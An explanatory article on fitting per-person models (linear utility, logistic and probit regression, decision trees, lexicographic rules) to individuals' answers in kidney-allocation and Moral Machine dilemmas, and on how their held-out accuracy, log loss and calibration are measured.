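# How well models fitted to one person predict that person's moral choices

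## What is a per-person moral choice model, and how is its accuracy measured?

A per-person moral choice model is a statistical model that uses one person's answers to earlier moral dilemmas to predict how that person will answer a new one. Researchers in psychology, computer science and ethics build these models mostly from surveys in which a person repeatedly chooses between two options that differ on a few features. Most of the evidence comes from asking people which of two patients should receive a donated kidney, or whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail.

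### From a dilemma to a row of data

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked members of the public which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Either patient would gain two decades of life from the transplant. Patient A had two alcoholic drinks a day before the diagnosis, has no dependent children and has committed no serious crimes. Patient B did not drink, has one dependent child and has committed two serious crimes. Patient A was chosen in 41% of the answers and Patient B in 59%.

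To a model, each patient is a list of numbers.

| | Serious crimes | Child dependents | Drinks per day | Decades gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Patient B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Difference (A − B) | −2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The researcher also records the person's choice, as 1 for A and 0 for B. Each observation then consists of two feature lists, their difference, and the recorded choice. The difference in life gained, in the last column, is zero, so life gained cannot settle this case for anyone who looks only at differences. Swapping A and B flips every sign in the bottom row and changes a recorded 1 to a 0, so it should not matter which patient appeared on the left of the screen.

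A dilemma of this form is a pairwise comparison, in which the person must choose between two options described by the same features. Flanigan and Si (2026) point out in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that researchers often force this choice, so the same 1 or 0 is recorded for somebody who felt badly torn as for somebody who never hesitated. The difference row also drops some information. Two dependents against one and one against none both give a difference of 1, although a person might care a lot about the second gap and hardly at all about the first. Some models therefore use each option's full list of features.

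A per-person model uses these rows from one individual to estimate the probability that this person will pick the first option in any new pair. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, write the true probability as $H(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two feature lists, and the model's estimate as $\hat{H}$. Fitting means searching a model class (a family of candidate rules, such as all weighted sums of the features) for the rule that best reproduces the recorded answers. In the basic version, each person's model is fitted only to that person's answers.

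*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) lists the benefits that proponents claim for per-person moral choice models: automated decisions that reflect a particular person's moral values, gains in efficiency and scale, and some relief from human cognitive limits. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposes a collective use, in which a system learns a model of each voter, combines the models, and applies a voting rule to the predicted preferences when a real dilemma comes up.

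### Two sources of answers

Kidney allocation is a popular test case because algorithms already influence who receives which organ, donors are far scarcer than patients, and who should come first is a serious ethical question (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020, *Indecision Modeling*).

Boerstler and colleagues ran two kidney studies through Prolific, an online service that recruits survey participants. Each person could answer up to 600 comparisons over two weeks, in ten sessions of 60. Most comparisons paired two patients whose features took random values from fixed sets.

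| | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Decades of life gained; child dependents; alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis; past serious crimes | Years of life gained; elderly dependents; years on the waiting list; weekly hours of work possible after the transplant; obesity level |
| Values per feature | 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Random comparisons per session | 52 | 46 |
| People recruited | 30 | 82 |
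| People analysed | 19 | 52 |

(For decades gained in Study One, the main text of the paper has the values 0, 1 and 2, while the comparisons in its appendix go up to 3. Cousins and colleagues, who reused the data, give 1, 2 and 3.)

The remaining comparisons in each session were two attention checks, in which the transplant would shorten one patient's life, and six comparisons repeated across sessions to test whether people answered consistently. The researchers discarded every session in which a person failed an attention check, and excluded everyone who gave fewer than 300 answers. The second rule removed about 37% of the recruits in both studies, reducing the samples from 30 to 19 and from 82 to 52, so the results describe people willing to judge hundreds of kidney cases in two weeks. Boerstler and colleagues also note that the samples were small and concentrated in the United States,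 that the participants had no stake in the outcome, and that doctors or kidney patients might answer differently.

The other source is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whether a driverless car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve. Each session has 13 dilemmas. In one example from *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018), staying on course kills three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills the car's three passengers, a child and two adults. The site builds its dilemmas from twenty characters who differ in age, gender, fitness, social status and species. It also varies whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians have a green light.

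Kim and colleagues describe each outcome of a dilemma by how many characters of each type it would save and by factors such as the traffic light. They then use a fixed table to convert the 24 counts into 18 more abstract features, such as "old" and "female". They record the choice as 1 for swerving and 0 for staying.

Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 Moral Machine comparisons from 1,303,778 people, an average of 14 each. The kidney studies have only a few dozen people but hundreds of answers from each. A method that works well with one kind of dataset may do badly with the other. Results from each source also concern only one narrow kind of choice, with the relevant facts already listed.

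### Held-out accuracy

Reproducing all of a person's recorded answers shows very little about a model, because a lookup table could do the same and still could not predict the answer to a new pair. Nearly all possible pairs are new. The four features in Study One allow 81 different patients and therefore 6,561 ordered comparisons, and a person who completed all ten sessions saw at most 520 random ones. Study Two has more than five million possible comparisons.

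The researcher splits each person's answers into a training set and a held-out set, fits the model using only the training set, and then has it predict the held-out answers from the feature lists alone. Held-out accuracy is the share of those answers the model predicts correctly. A prediction counts as "A" when the model's probability for A exceeds 50%.

Studies split each person's answers in different ways. Cousins and colleagues trained on a random 70% of each person's answers, tested on the other 30%, and repeated this with 20 random splits. After removing the recurring comparisons and the failed sessions, they had 15 people in Study One with about 383 answers each (roughly 115 of them held out) and 40 people in Study Two with about 330 each. Kim and colleagues had only 13 answers per person, so they trained on the first eight and tested on the last five.

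When a model is tested on five held-out answers from one person, its measured accuracy can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. If its true accuracy for that person is 80%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points, compared with about 4 points with 115 answers. Averages over many Moral Machine respondents can still be informative, but the figure for any single respondent is nearly useless.

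A random split also makes the test easier, because the held-out answers come from the same days as the training answers. It measures how well a model fills gaps in a period it has already covered. It does not test the harder task of predicting what the person will say next month.

### What an accuracy figure has to beat

The simplest baseline is random guessing, which is right 50% of the time on average when there are two options. In the kidney studies, always predicting the patient on the left does equally well on average, because the patients are placed at random. In the Moral Machine, one option is always to leave the car on its course, so for a person who nearly always refuses to swerve, always predicting "stay" is much more accurate than guessing. A model of that person should be credited only for its improvement over that constant prediction.

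Even in the kidney studies, 50% is too low a baseline, because many random comparisons are easy. In a dominance pair, one patient is at least as good as the other on every feature and better on at least one. If each of Study One's four features takes one of three values at random, 30 in 81 comparisons, or 37%, are dominance pairs. People almost always agree on the most obvious ones. When Boerstler and colleagues offered a choice between a patient with no crimes, two dependents, no drinking and three decades to gain, and one with two crimes, no dependents, four drinks a day and one decade to gain, 99.5% of answers favored the first. A predictor that always picked the better patient in dominance pairs and guessed at random on the rest would score about 69% for a person who never goes against dominance, without any information about that person's priorities.

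A more demanding baseline is a one-feature rule, such as "give the kidney to the patient with more dependents". The researcher tries each feature on the training set, keeps the best one for each person, and tosses a coin when the two patients tie. Cousins and colleagues cite several studies in which simple heuristics predicted human responses well. For example, a person might decide by dependents first and use other features only to break ties. Two random patients in Study One tie on dependents a third of the time, so the one-feature rule would correctly predict the two thirds of this person's answers where there is no tie and, on average, half of the rest, for a total of 83%. A more complex model that scored 84% for the same person would have learned almost nothing about how they break ties.

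The most relevant baseline for a per-person model is a single model for everybody. The researcher pools all the answers, fits one set of parameters, and uses it to predict each individual's choices. Kim and colleagues included two pooled models among their benchmarks because comparing a shared set of weights with their full model shows what individual differences contribute. A pooled model is hard to beat when people agree, but it must mispredict some of them when they disagree. On the comparison between Patients A and B above, no model that gives everyone the same prediction can match more than 59% of the answers, which leaves individual models room to improve on the other 41%.

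Published comparisons do not always include these baselines. Cousins and colleagues compared their method with ten others, from logistic regression to random forests, but all ten are fitted to individuals and none is a one-feature rule. Their results can therefore rank the methods but cannot show how much of the accuracy came from fitting a separate model to each person.

### Confidence, log loss and calibration

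Accuracy counts a probability of 51% and a probability of 99% as the same prediction. The difference matters for many uses, since a decision aid might reasonably act on a 99% prediction but ask the person about a 51% one.

Log loss measures how much probability a model gave to the options the person actually chose. The penalty for each held-out answer is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the chosen option. Log loss is the average penalty over the held-out set, and lower is better. The penalty is 0 if the model gave the chosen option 100% and 0.69 if it gave 50%, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Many models are already fitted by minimising log loss on the training set, often under the name cross-entropy, which is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the person's recorded choices.

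Suppose two models make the same ten predictions about one person's choices, and eight are right. The first model assigns a probability of 80% to each predicted choice, and the second assigns 99%.

| | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% each time | 80% | 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.50 |
| 99% each time | 80% | 0.8 × 0.010 + 0.2 × 4.605 = 0.93 |

The two models have the same accuracy. But the second has a worse log loss than the 0.69 it would get by giving each option a 50% chance, because its two confident mistakes raise the loss more than its eight confident correct predictions lower it.

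The first model is also well calibrated on this small sample, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated model gives options an 80% probability, the person should choose them about 80% of the time. The second model is overconfident because it gives its favoured options 99%, but the person chooses them only 80% of the time. A model can be calibrated and still be useless for prediction. If it returned 50% for every kidney comparison, it would be calibrated because the patients are placed at random, but it would not indicate which patient the person would choose.

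Researchers can fit a model by optimising one measure and report its performance using another. Cousins and colleagues fitted one version of their model with cross-entropy and another with hinge loss, which they consider better suited to right-or-wrong scoring. They then compared the accuracy of both versions with that of the other methods.

Calibration is also difficult to check for a single person. Sorting 115 held-out answers into five bands of predicted probability leaves about 23 in each. In a band where the true frequency is 80%, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which is enough to hide moderate overconfidence. Pooling the bands across people reduces this error, but a model that is overconfident about some people and underconfident about others can then look well calibrated on average.

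## How does a linear utility model learn one person's moral weights?

A linear utility model gives each option a score by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the results. "Utility" is the economists' word for such a score. For an option with feature list $x$,

$$u(x) = w \cdot x = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_d x_d .$$

The weights $w$ belong to one person and stay the same in every comparison that person answers. The Bradley-Terry rule then turns the difference between two scores into a choice probability:

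$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (x_A - x_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a probability. A score difference of zero gives 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the difference increases and 0% as it decreases.

The table applies the model to two kidney comparisons, using invented weights. In both, patient A has one more dependent, would gain one more decade of life and has committed one fewer crime than patient B.

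| | Weight | Contribution if A had 4 more drinks a day | Contribution if A had 2 more drinks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child dependents (+1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Decades gained (+1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Drinks per day (+4 or +2) | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Serious crimes (−1) | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Score difference | | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Probability of choosing A | | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Four extra drinks a day almost cancel A's advantages, so this person is about equally likely to pick either patient. With two extra drinks, they are clearly more likely to pick A. For the pair on which Boerstler and colleagues' respondents split 41 to 59, these weights give a score difference of −1.2, which corresponds to a 23% chance that this person picks Patient A.

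The ratios between weights work as exchange rates. For this person, one decade of life offsets two drinks a day, and one dependent offsets eight years of life. A single weight is harder to interpret because its size depends on the unit of measurement. The weight on drinks is smaller than the weight on dependents, yet the largest possible gap in drinks in Study One (four a day) moves the score by 2.0, while the largest gap in dependents (two) moves it by 1.6.

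### Fitting the weights to the answers

The researcher never observes the weights, only the difference rows and the choices. Maximum likelihood estimation looks for the weights under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. Write $d_j$ for the difference row of comparison $j$, and $y_j$ for the choice, 1 for A and 0 for B. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood,

$$\ell(w) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big[\, y_j \ln \sigma(w \cdot d_j) + (1 - y_j) \ln\big(1 - \sigma(w \cdot d_j)\big) \Big] .$$

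Maximising $\ell$ is equivalent to minimising log loss on the training answers. This is logistic regression with feature differences as the predictors. It has no intercept, because two identical patients should each have a 50% chance of being chosen.

Suppose the person chose A in both comparisons in the table. With the invented weights, the joint probability of those two answers is 0.52 × 0.75 = 0.39. If the weight on drinks were −0.7 instead of −0.5, the two score differences would be −0.7 and 0.7, and the joint probability would fall to 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.22. The milder penalty for drinking therefore fits these answers better, and no penalty would fit them better still. The fitted weight can be negative only if the person turned down the heavier drinker in other comparisons.

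Software finds the best weights by moving uphill from some starting point. The direction of steepest ascent is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big( y_j - \sigma(w \cdot d_j) \big)\, d_j .$$

Each answer adjusts the weights in proportion to its difference row and to the error in the current prediction. An answer to which the model already gave a 99% probability barely changes them. When all the weights are zero, every prediction is 50%, so a choice of the patient with four extra drinks raises the weight on drinks, changing it four times as much as the weight on dependents. The search ends when the adjustments from all the answers cancel out.

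The log-likelihood is concave, so the search for its maximum can't get stuck on a lower peak. Noothigattu and colleagues cite this as a reason for choosing linear scores, since it let them fit models for 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors. The reason is computational and isn't evidence about whether people weigh dilemmas linearly.

### Where the randomness comes from

Even with fixed weights, a person may choose the higher-scoring patient with a probability below 1. The standard explanation is that the person's appraisal of each option varies from one occasion to the next. The perceived value is $U(x) = w \cdot x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise drawn separately for each option, and the person picks the option with the higher perceived value at that moment.

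The shape of the noise determines the formula. If $\varepsilon$ follows a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the difference between two draws follows a logistic distribution, and the Bradley-Terry rule results. If $\varepsilon$ is normal, the result is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which goes back to papers by Thurstone in 1927 and Mosteller in 1951. Noothigattu and colleagues used this version and gave each option's noise a variance of ½, so that the difference between two draws has variance 1 and

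$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \Phi\big(w \cdot (x_A - x_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Fitting this version is called probit regression.

In practice the two rules are hard to tell apart. Dividing the invented weights by 1.6 and applying $\Phi$ gives 0.52 and 0.75 for the two comparisons in the table, the same as the logistic rule to two decimals. The rules differ on easy cases. At a score difference of 5, the probability that the person goes against the score is about 1 in 150 under the logistic rule and about 1 in 1,100 under the rescaled normal rule. A single careless click on an obvious pair will therefore distort the Thurstone-Mosteller model's weights more than the logistic model's.

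Neither model can separate the strength of a person's values from the amount of noise. If the noise is multiplied by a factor $s$, the choice probability becomes $\sigma(w \cdot (x_A - x_B)/s)$. Doubling all the weights and doubling the noise leaves every probability unchanged, so researchers can estimate only the ratio $w/s$, however many answers the person gives. By convention, they fix the noise at a standard size.

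This limits what a comparison between people can show. If a second person's fitted weights were all three times as large (2.4, 3.0, −1.5 and −0.9), the exchange rates would be identical, but the two probabilities in the table would rise from 0.52 and 0.75 to 0.57 and 0.96. This person may care three times as much about everything or may just answer more consistently. Their larger weight on dependents (2.4 against 0.8) doesn't show that dependents matter more to them relative to the other features. Boerstler and colleagues rescaled each participant's weights so that their squares sum to 1, which would give these two people the same weights (0.57, 0.71, −0.36 and −0.21). The rescaling makes priorities comparable between people but discards the information about consistency.

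### Perfectly consistent answers

Maximum likelihood has no finite solution when some set of weights gives the chosen option the higher score in every training comparison, because scaling up those weights always makes every recorded choice more probable. In the table below, the person chose A in both earlier comparisons.

| Weights multiplied by | P(A) at original score difference 0.1 | P(A) at original score difference 1.1 | Log-likelihood of the two choices |
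|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.750 | −0.93 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.99998 | −0.31 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | almost exactly 1 | −0.00005 |

The log-likelihood keeps rising towards zero without reaching it, so no set of finite weights is best. Statisticians call this separation. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which patient scores higher, so held-out accuracy need not fall, but the probabilities become useless. With the weights multiplied by 100, one held-out answer that goes against the score in the easier pair adds 110 to the log loss, compared with 0.69 for a 50% prediction.

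Separation can occur when a person follows a strict rule. Boerstler and colleagues simulated respondents who give the kidney to the patient with more dependents, breaking ties by lower alcohol use, then fewer crimes, then more life gained. This rule doesn't add up scores, but when each feature has three values, a linear model can reproduce all its choices with weights of 27 per dependent, −4.5 per daily drink, −3 per crime and 1 per decade of life gained. The weights work because any difference in one feature outweighs all differences in the later ones combined. Since the simulated respondents always follow the rule, their maximum likelihood weights are infinite.

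The other cause is too few answers. Noothigattu and colleagues had about 14 answers per person and 23 features. When the 14 difference rows are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), any pattern of answers, even a random one, can be fitted by some set of 23 weights. The number of characters is also a redundant feature, because it is the sum of the 20 counts of character types. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give identical scores. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that so few answers may not give accurate individual models, but they describe only plain maximum likelihood, with no safeguard against infinite weights. They then average the weights over all voters to model society. If the software stopped each fit at an arbitrary point while its weights were still growing, the voters whose weights had grown largest by then would count the most in that average.

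Regularisation is the usual cure. The researcher subtracts a penalty for large weights from the log-likelihood and maximises

$$\ell(w) - \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_k^2 .$$

The log-likelihood can never rise above zero, while the penalty grows without limit as the weights get larger, so the best weights are now finite. There is also only one best set. The constant $\lambda$ controls how strongly the penalty pulls the weights towards zero, and the predictions towards 50%. Researchers usually choose it by cross-validation, in which they hold out each part of the training set in turn, fit the model to the rest, and keep the value of $\lambda$ that gives the best predictions on the held-out parts.

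Suppose a model has one feature, the number of dependents, and a person answers 10 comparisons in which one patient has one more dependent, choosing that patient every time. Without a penalty, the weight is infinite and the model predicts the same choice next time with 100% probability. With $\lambda = 1$, the weight is 1.6 and the probability is 84%. After 100 such answers, the same penalty gives a weight of 3.4 and a probability of 97%. It seems right that the model becomes more confident with more evidence, although the exact figures depend on $\lambda$ as well as the person's answers.

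The penalty also depends on units. If the researcher records life gained in years instead of decades, the same preference has a weight of 0.1 instead of 1.0 and incurs a hundredth of the penalty, so it is good practice to put all features on a common scale first. Cousins and colleagues included the elastic net, a regularised linear model, among their benchmarks. It combines the squared penalty with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, and this second penalty can set some weights to exactly zero.

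### From shared scores to individual weights

The kidney literature began with scores that everybody shared. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 289 people to judge all 28 pairs of eight fictional patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. The researchers pooled the 8,092 answers and fitted the Bradley-Terry model in its original form, which gives each patient $i$ a positive score $p_i$:

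$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} .$$

Setting $p_i = e^{u(x_i)}$ turns this into the logistic rule. The young, healthy, light-drinking patient scored 1, the same patient with skin cancer scored 0.236, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with cancer scored 0.003.

The ratio of two such scores gives the odds of a choice, not relative moral worth. Freedman and colleagues point out that scores of 1 and 0.236 mean few respondents would pass over the healthy patient, not that saving that patient is more than four times as important. In their kidney exchange simulations, they used the scores only to break ties between solutions that gave transplants to the same number of patients.

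They also fitted a version in which each patient's score depends linearly on the three attributes, plus an error term for each patient. Noothigattu and colleagues, working in parallel, went further and fitted separate linear weights to each voter. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, returned to the 289 respondents and objected that a single set of scores always ranks the light drinker above the heavy drinker, although some respondents had chosen otherwise. Her model lets the weights vary across people according to a normal distribution. It estimates how widely priorities differ in the group, but not the weights of any particular respondent. Boerstler and colleagues had hundreds of answers from each participant, so they could fit the model to individuals.

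### What the linear form assumes

The weights are constant, so a second dependent must count as much as the first. Cousins and colleagues cite people who consider only whether a patient has any dependents, which a weighted sum of the raw number cannot represent. The researcher can add a column that is 1 for patients with any dependents and 0 for the rest. The model stays linear in its weights and is fitted as before, but the researcher has to think of the column, and estimating each extra weight requires more of the person's answers.

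The features also contribute independently, so a decade of life adds the same amount to a parent's score as to the score of someone with no children. Freedman and colleagues fitted one version of their model with a separate score for each of the eight patients, which allows a rough check. If the attributes did not interact, skin cancer would multiply every patient's score by the same factor. Dividing the published scores gives factors of 0.24 for young light drinkers, 0.35 for young heavy drinkers, 0.34 for old light drinkers and 0.24 for old heavy drinkers. These factors are fairly close, but they come from many people's choices pooled together. Pooling people with different linear weights can make the factors vary even if the attributes don't interact for any one person, and it can also hide interactions that individuals do have.

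Since each option has a single score, the model's predicted preferences cannot run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. The scores also link the probabilities. If a person chooses A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the logistic rule multiplies the two odds of 3 to 1 to get 9 to 1, which means the person should choose A over C 90% of the time. Under the normal rule, the figure is 91%. Real choices may not follow these constraints, and the model treats a person's circular preferences as noise.

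Finally, the model assumes that presentation does not matter, so swapping the two patients on the screen should change the probability of choosing a given side from, say, 70% to 30%. Boerstler and colleagues randomised the sides for each participant, so a habit of clicking on the left would mostly add noise. Freedman and colleagues balanced the order only between participants. For half of them, the patient with the lower number was on top in every pair, and patients were numbered by age (young first), then health (healthy before cancer), then drinking (light before heavy). Someone in that half who always clicked the top patient would have given answers perfectly consistent with putting youth first, general health second and drinking third. Pooling the two halves cancels the error, but in a model fitted to that person's answers, the clicking habit would appear as a set of moral priorities.

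In the Moral Machine, one of the two options always requires the car to swerve, and randomising their positions on the screen cannot remove that difference. The 23 features that Noothigattu and colleagues used describe who would die, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. None records which option involves swerving, and the model has no intercept. If a person refuses on principle to let the car swerve, that refusal can only appear in the fit as noise or in the weights for the characters who happened to be in the way. Adding a feature equal to 1 for the option that requires swerving would give the refusal a separate weight.

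## What can decision trees, rules of thumb and flexible learners represent that a linear model cannot?

The linear model describes a person who gives every feature a fixed weight and adds up the results. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public between January and July 2024 to find out how people describe their own reasoning. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee designing rules for allocating kidneys. They said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between two patients in each of three comparisons, explaining their reasons as they chose.

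Each patient had six features: years of life gained, dependents, obesity level, weekly work hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. The researchers built the first comparison during the interview from two features the participant had just called relevant, one favouring each patient. The other two comparisons were the same for everybody and came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, where many people had changed their answers to them. Of the 20 interviewees, 14 chose Patient A in one of these two comparisons and 12 chose Patient A in the other.

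### What people said they did

Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or transformed a feature in some other way. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One explained that the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Four participants, possibly including some of those three, counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five to ten years. That threshold came partly from the interviewers, who had told everyone that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

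Seven participants ignored small differences between patients. One dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time and based the decision on life expectancy. In difficult cases, eight participants decided by a single feature, while four gave each patient points. One of the four counted three advantages for one patient and two for the other, then added that dependents and years of life should count for more.

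Some features mattered only in certain contexts. Two participants said that having children should count only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave waiting time more weight when the two patients were otherwise similar.

These accounts don't rule out weighted sums. The interviewers also showed participants five decision strategies, and most said that giving each feature a priority weight came closest to what they did, with if-then rules in second place. They could say which features mattered more but couldn't put numbers on the weights. Keswani and colleagues add that many people confused their own strategy with the policy they would recommend. Three comparisons per person are too few to check whether anyone followed the rule they described.

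Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) reviewed 277 studies in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics* and similarly argue that people facing moral decisions often rely on heuristics, emotions and convictions that a standard weighted sum leaves out. Yet of the health studies in their review that fitted choice models, only one used a different decision rule, which allowed for respondents who regard certain trade-offs as taboo.

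### Thresholds that no weights can reproduce

Suppose a person gives the kidney to whichever patient has dependents. If both or neither have dependents, the person chooses the patient who would gain more years of life.

| Patient A | Patient B | Difference in dependents | Difference in decades | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dependent, 1 decade | 0 dependents, 2 decades | +1 | −1 | A |
| 1 dependent, 2 decades | 2 dependents, 1 decade | −1 | +1 | A |

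The two difference rows contain the same numbers with opposite signs, so a linear model that gives A a probability of 70% in the first comparison must give A 30% in the second. Whatever its weights, the model predicts at most one of these choices correctly, unless it gives 50% on both. More answers from the same person won't fix this, but adding the "any dependents" column described earlier will.

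A linear model can represent a threshold in a feature that has only two values, because one weight can produce any gap between two scores. It can also fit the person's choices when the person never trades that feature off against another. It cannot fit them when going from none to one outweighs a difference in another feature, but going from one to two does not outweigh that same difference.

Thresholds on the gap between patients are harder to represent. One interviewee put years of life first and considered dependents only if the patients were close on years. Suppose that "close" means a gap of less than five years, and take three patients:

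- X would gain 10 years and has two dependents.
- Y would gain 14 years and has one dependent.
- Z would gain 18 years and has no dependents.

X and Y are close in age, so X beats Y on dependents, and Y beats Z for the same reason. But X and Z are eight years apart, so Z beats X, and the preferences are circular. No model that gives each patient a single score can reproduce all three choices, however it calculates the score.

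### Lexicographic rules and tallying

A lexicographic rule ranks the features by importance and decides by the first one on which the options differ, as a dictionary orders words by their first differing letter. Later features can't compensate for a loss on an earlier one. The best-known example in psychology is take-the-best, which *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) proposed as a model of how people draw factual conclusions with limited time and knowledge. A moral dilemma has no correct answer to order the features by, so the order has to come from the person's own priorities.

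A linear model can reproduce a lexicographic rule exactly if its weights fall fast enough. In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek states that for features with two values, each weight must exceed the sum of all later weights, as in 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. When features have more values, the weights must fall faster, as in the earlier example with 27 per dependent and 1 per decade of life, because the smallest gap on one feature must outweigh the largest gaps on all later features combined.

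A linear model cannot fully reproduce a rule that always puts one feature first if that feature varies continuously. A person who always puts life gained first would let one extra day, or even one extra hour, outweigh two dependents. In a linear model with any finite weight on life gained, the dependents outweigh a small enough difference in life gained. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) argues that lexicographic rules look unreasonable mainly because of such marginal cases. Kidney surveys that use coarse steps, such as whole decades, largely avoid these cases.

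Even when the weights don't satisfy Şimşek's condition, the two kinds of rule usually agree. Şimşek fitted linear rules to 51 datasets from fields such as medicine, biology and sport, and checked how often the highest-weighted feature on which two objects differed gave the same decision as the full sum. In the median dataset, the decisions matched for 85% of pairs when the features were numeric and 96% when they were two-valued. A person who follows a strict order of priorities may therefore answer most comparisons the same way as someone who adds up weights that rank the features in that order. The datasets don't record moral choices, though, and agreement could be lower in the kidney surveys, where the features vary independently.

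People probably differ in which rule they use. In *Fast and effective*, 26 people each made 600 quick choices between job candidates, using importance weights that the experimenters supplied. The researchers classified 59% of them as adding up weighted features and 29% as using take-the-best. This wasn't a moral task, but it suggests that many people can trade off several features quickly, even if they would struggle to explain how.

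Tallying ignores priorities among features. The person counts how many features favour each patient and chooses the patient with the higher count. A linear model with equal weights reproduces this exactly when each feature has two values, but not when features have three or more, because tallying treats a narrow advantage and a wide one alike.

| | Dependents | Decades gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
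| P | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| R | 0 | 3 | 2 |

If more is better on each feature, P beats Q on dependents and decades, Q beats R on dependents and waiting time, and R beats P on decades and waiting time. Tallying therefore prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P, each by two features to one, so the preferences again form a cycle. No model that gives each patient their own score, linear or otherwise, can reproduce all three choices.

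### Decision trees

A decision tree predicts a choice through a sequence of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one feature with a threshold. The answers lead from the top of the tree to an end point, called a leaf. The leaf predicts the choice the person made most often in the training comparisons that ended there. The share of those comparisons in which they chose A is the estimated probability of choosing A.

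Software grows the tree from the top down, starting with all the training comparisons in one group. It tries every feature and threshold and keeps the question that best separates the A choices from the B choices. Cousins and colleagues measured separation by Gini impurity, which for two options is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of A choices in a group. Impurity is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 for a group with only one kind of choice.

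Suppose a person chose A in 50 of 100 comparisons, and the software is weighing up two possible first questions.

| Question | Yes | No | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Patient A have at least one dependent? | 42 A, 18 B | 8 A, 32 B | 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.38 |
| Does Patient B have at least two drinks a day? | 30 A, 20 B | 20 A, 30 B | 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.48 |

The question about dependents reduces the impurity from 0.5 to 0.38, so it goes at the top. The software then repeats the search within each of the two groups until the groups are pure or reach a preset limit. It never revises an earlier question.

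Trees suit context-dependent rules. If dependents matter to someone only when the patient is young, the tree can split on age first, then on dependents only in the "young" branch. A linear model with the same features has to give dependents one weight for all ages.

Decision trees, however, have trouble with ordinary trade-offs, even when they can use the differences between the patients. One example is the choices of a person who scores each patient by adding 1.0 per dependent and 1.1 per decade of life gained.

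| Difference in dependents (A − B) | Smallest difference in decades at which A wins |
|---|---|
| +2 | −1 |
| +1 | 0 |
| 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 |
| −2 | +2 |

On a graph with one difference on each axis, the linear model separates A from B with a single sloping line. Each question in a tree can only split the graph along a horizontal or vertical line, so the tree has to approximate the slope with a staircase. Here the tree needs seven questions, three to separate the four thresholds and four to apply them, while the linear model needs two weights. Each question also divides the remaining training answers, so the deeper parts of the tree may be based on only a few comparisons.

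Cousins and colleagues gave their trees each patient's features separately instead of the differences between the two patients. This lets a tree distinguish one dependent against none from two against one, but other comparisons take many questions. When patients can have zero to two dependents, for example, a tree needs six questions to establish whether patient A has more, patient B has more, or they tie.

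A decision tree can also give inconsistent answers when the patients swap places. For example, a tree might ask only whether Patient A, on the left, has at least one dependent, and predict A if so and B if not. If A has one dependent and B has two, the tree predicts that the person will choose the left-hand patient. After a swap, it still predicts the left-hand patient, who is now the one with two dependents. This can happen because the procedure for growing the tree doesn't require its questions about A to match those about B.

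Training on each comparison twice, once in each order, reduces this problem but doesn't guarantee consistency. Running the finished tree on both orders and averaging the probability it gives each patient does. Cousins and colleagues describe no such correction for their trees, but their logistic regression used differences and was symmetric from the start. Their comparison of the two methods therefore partly reflects how they coded the data for each.

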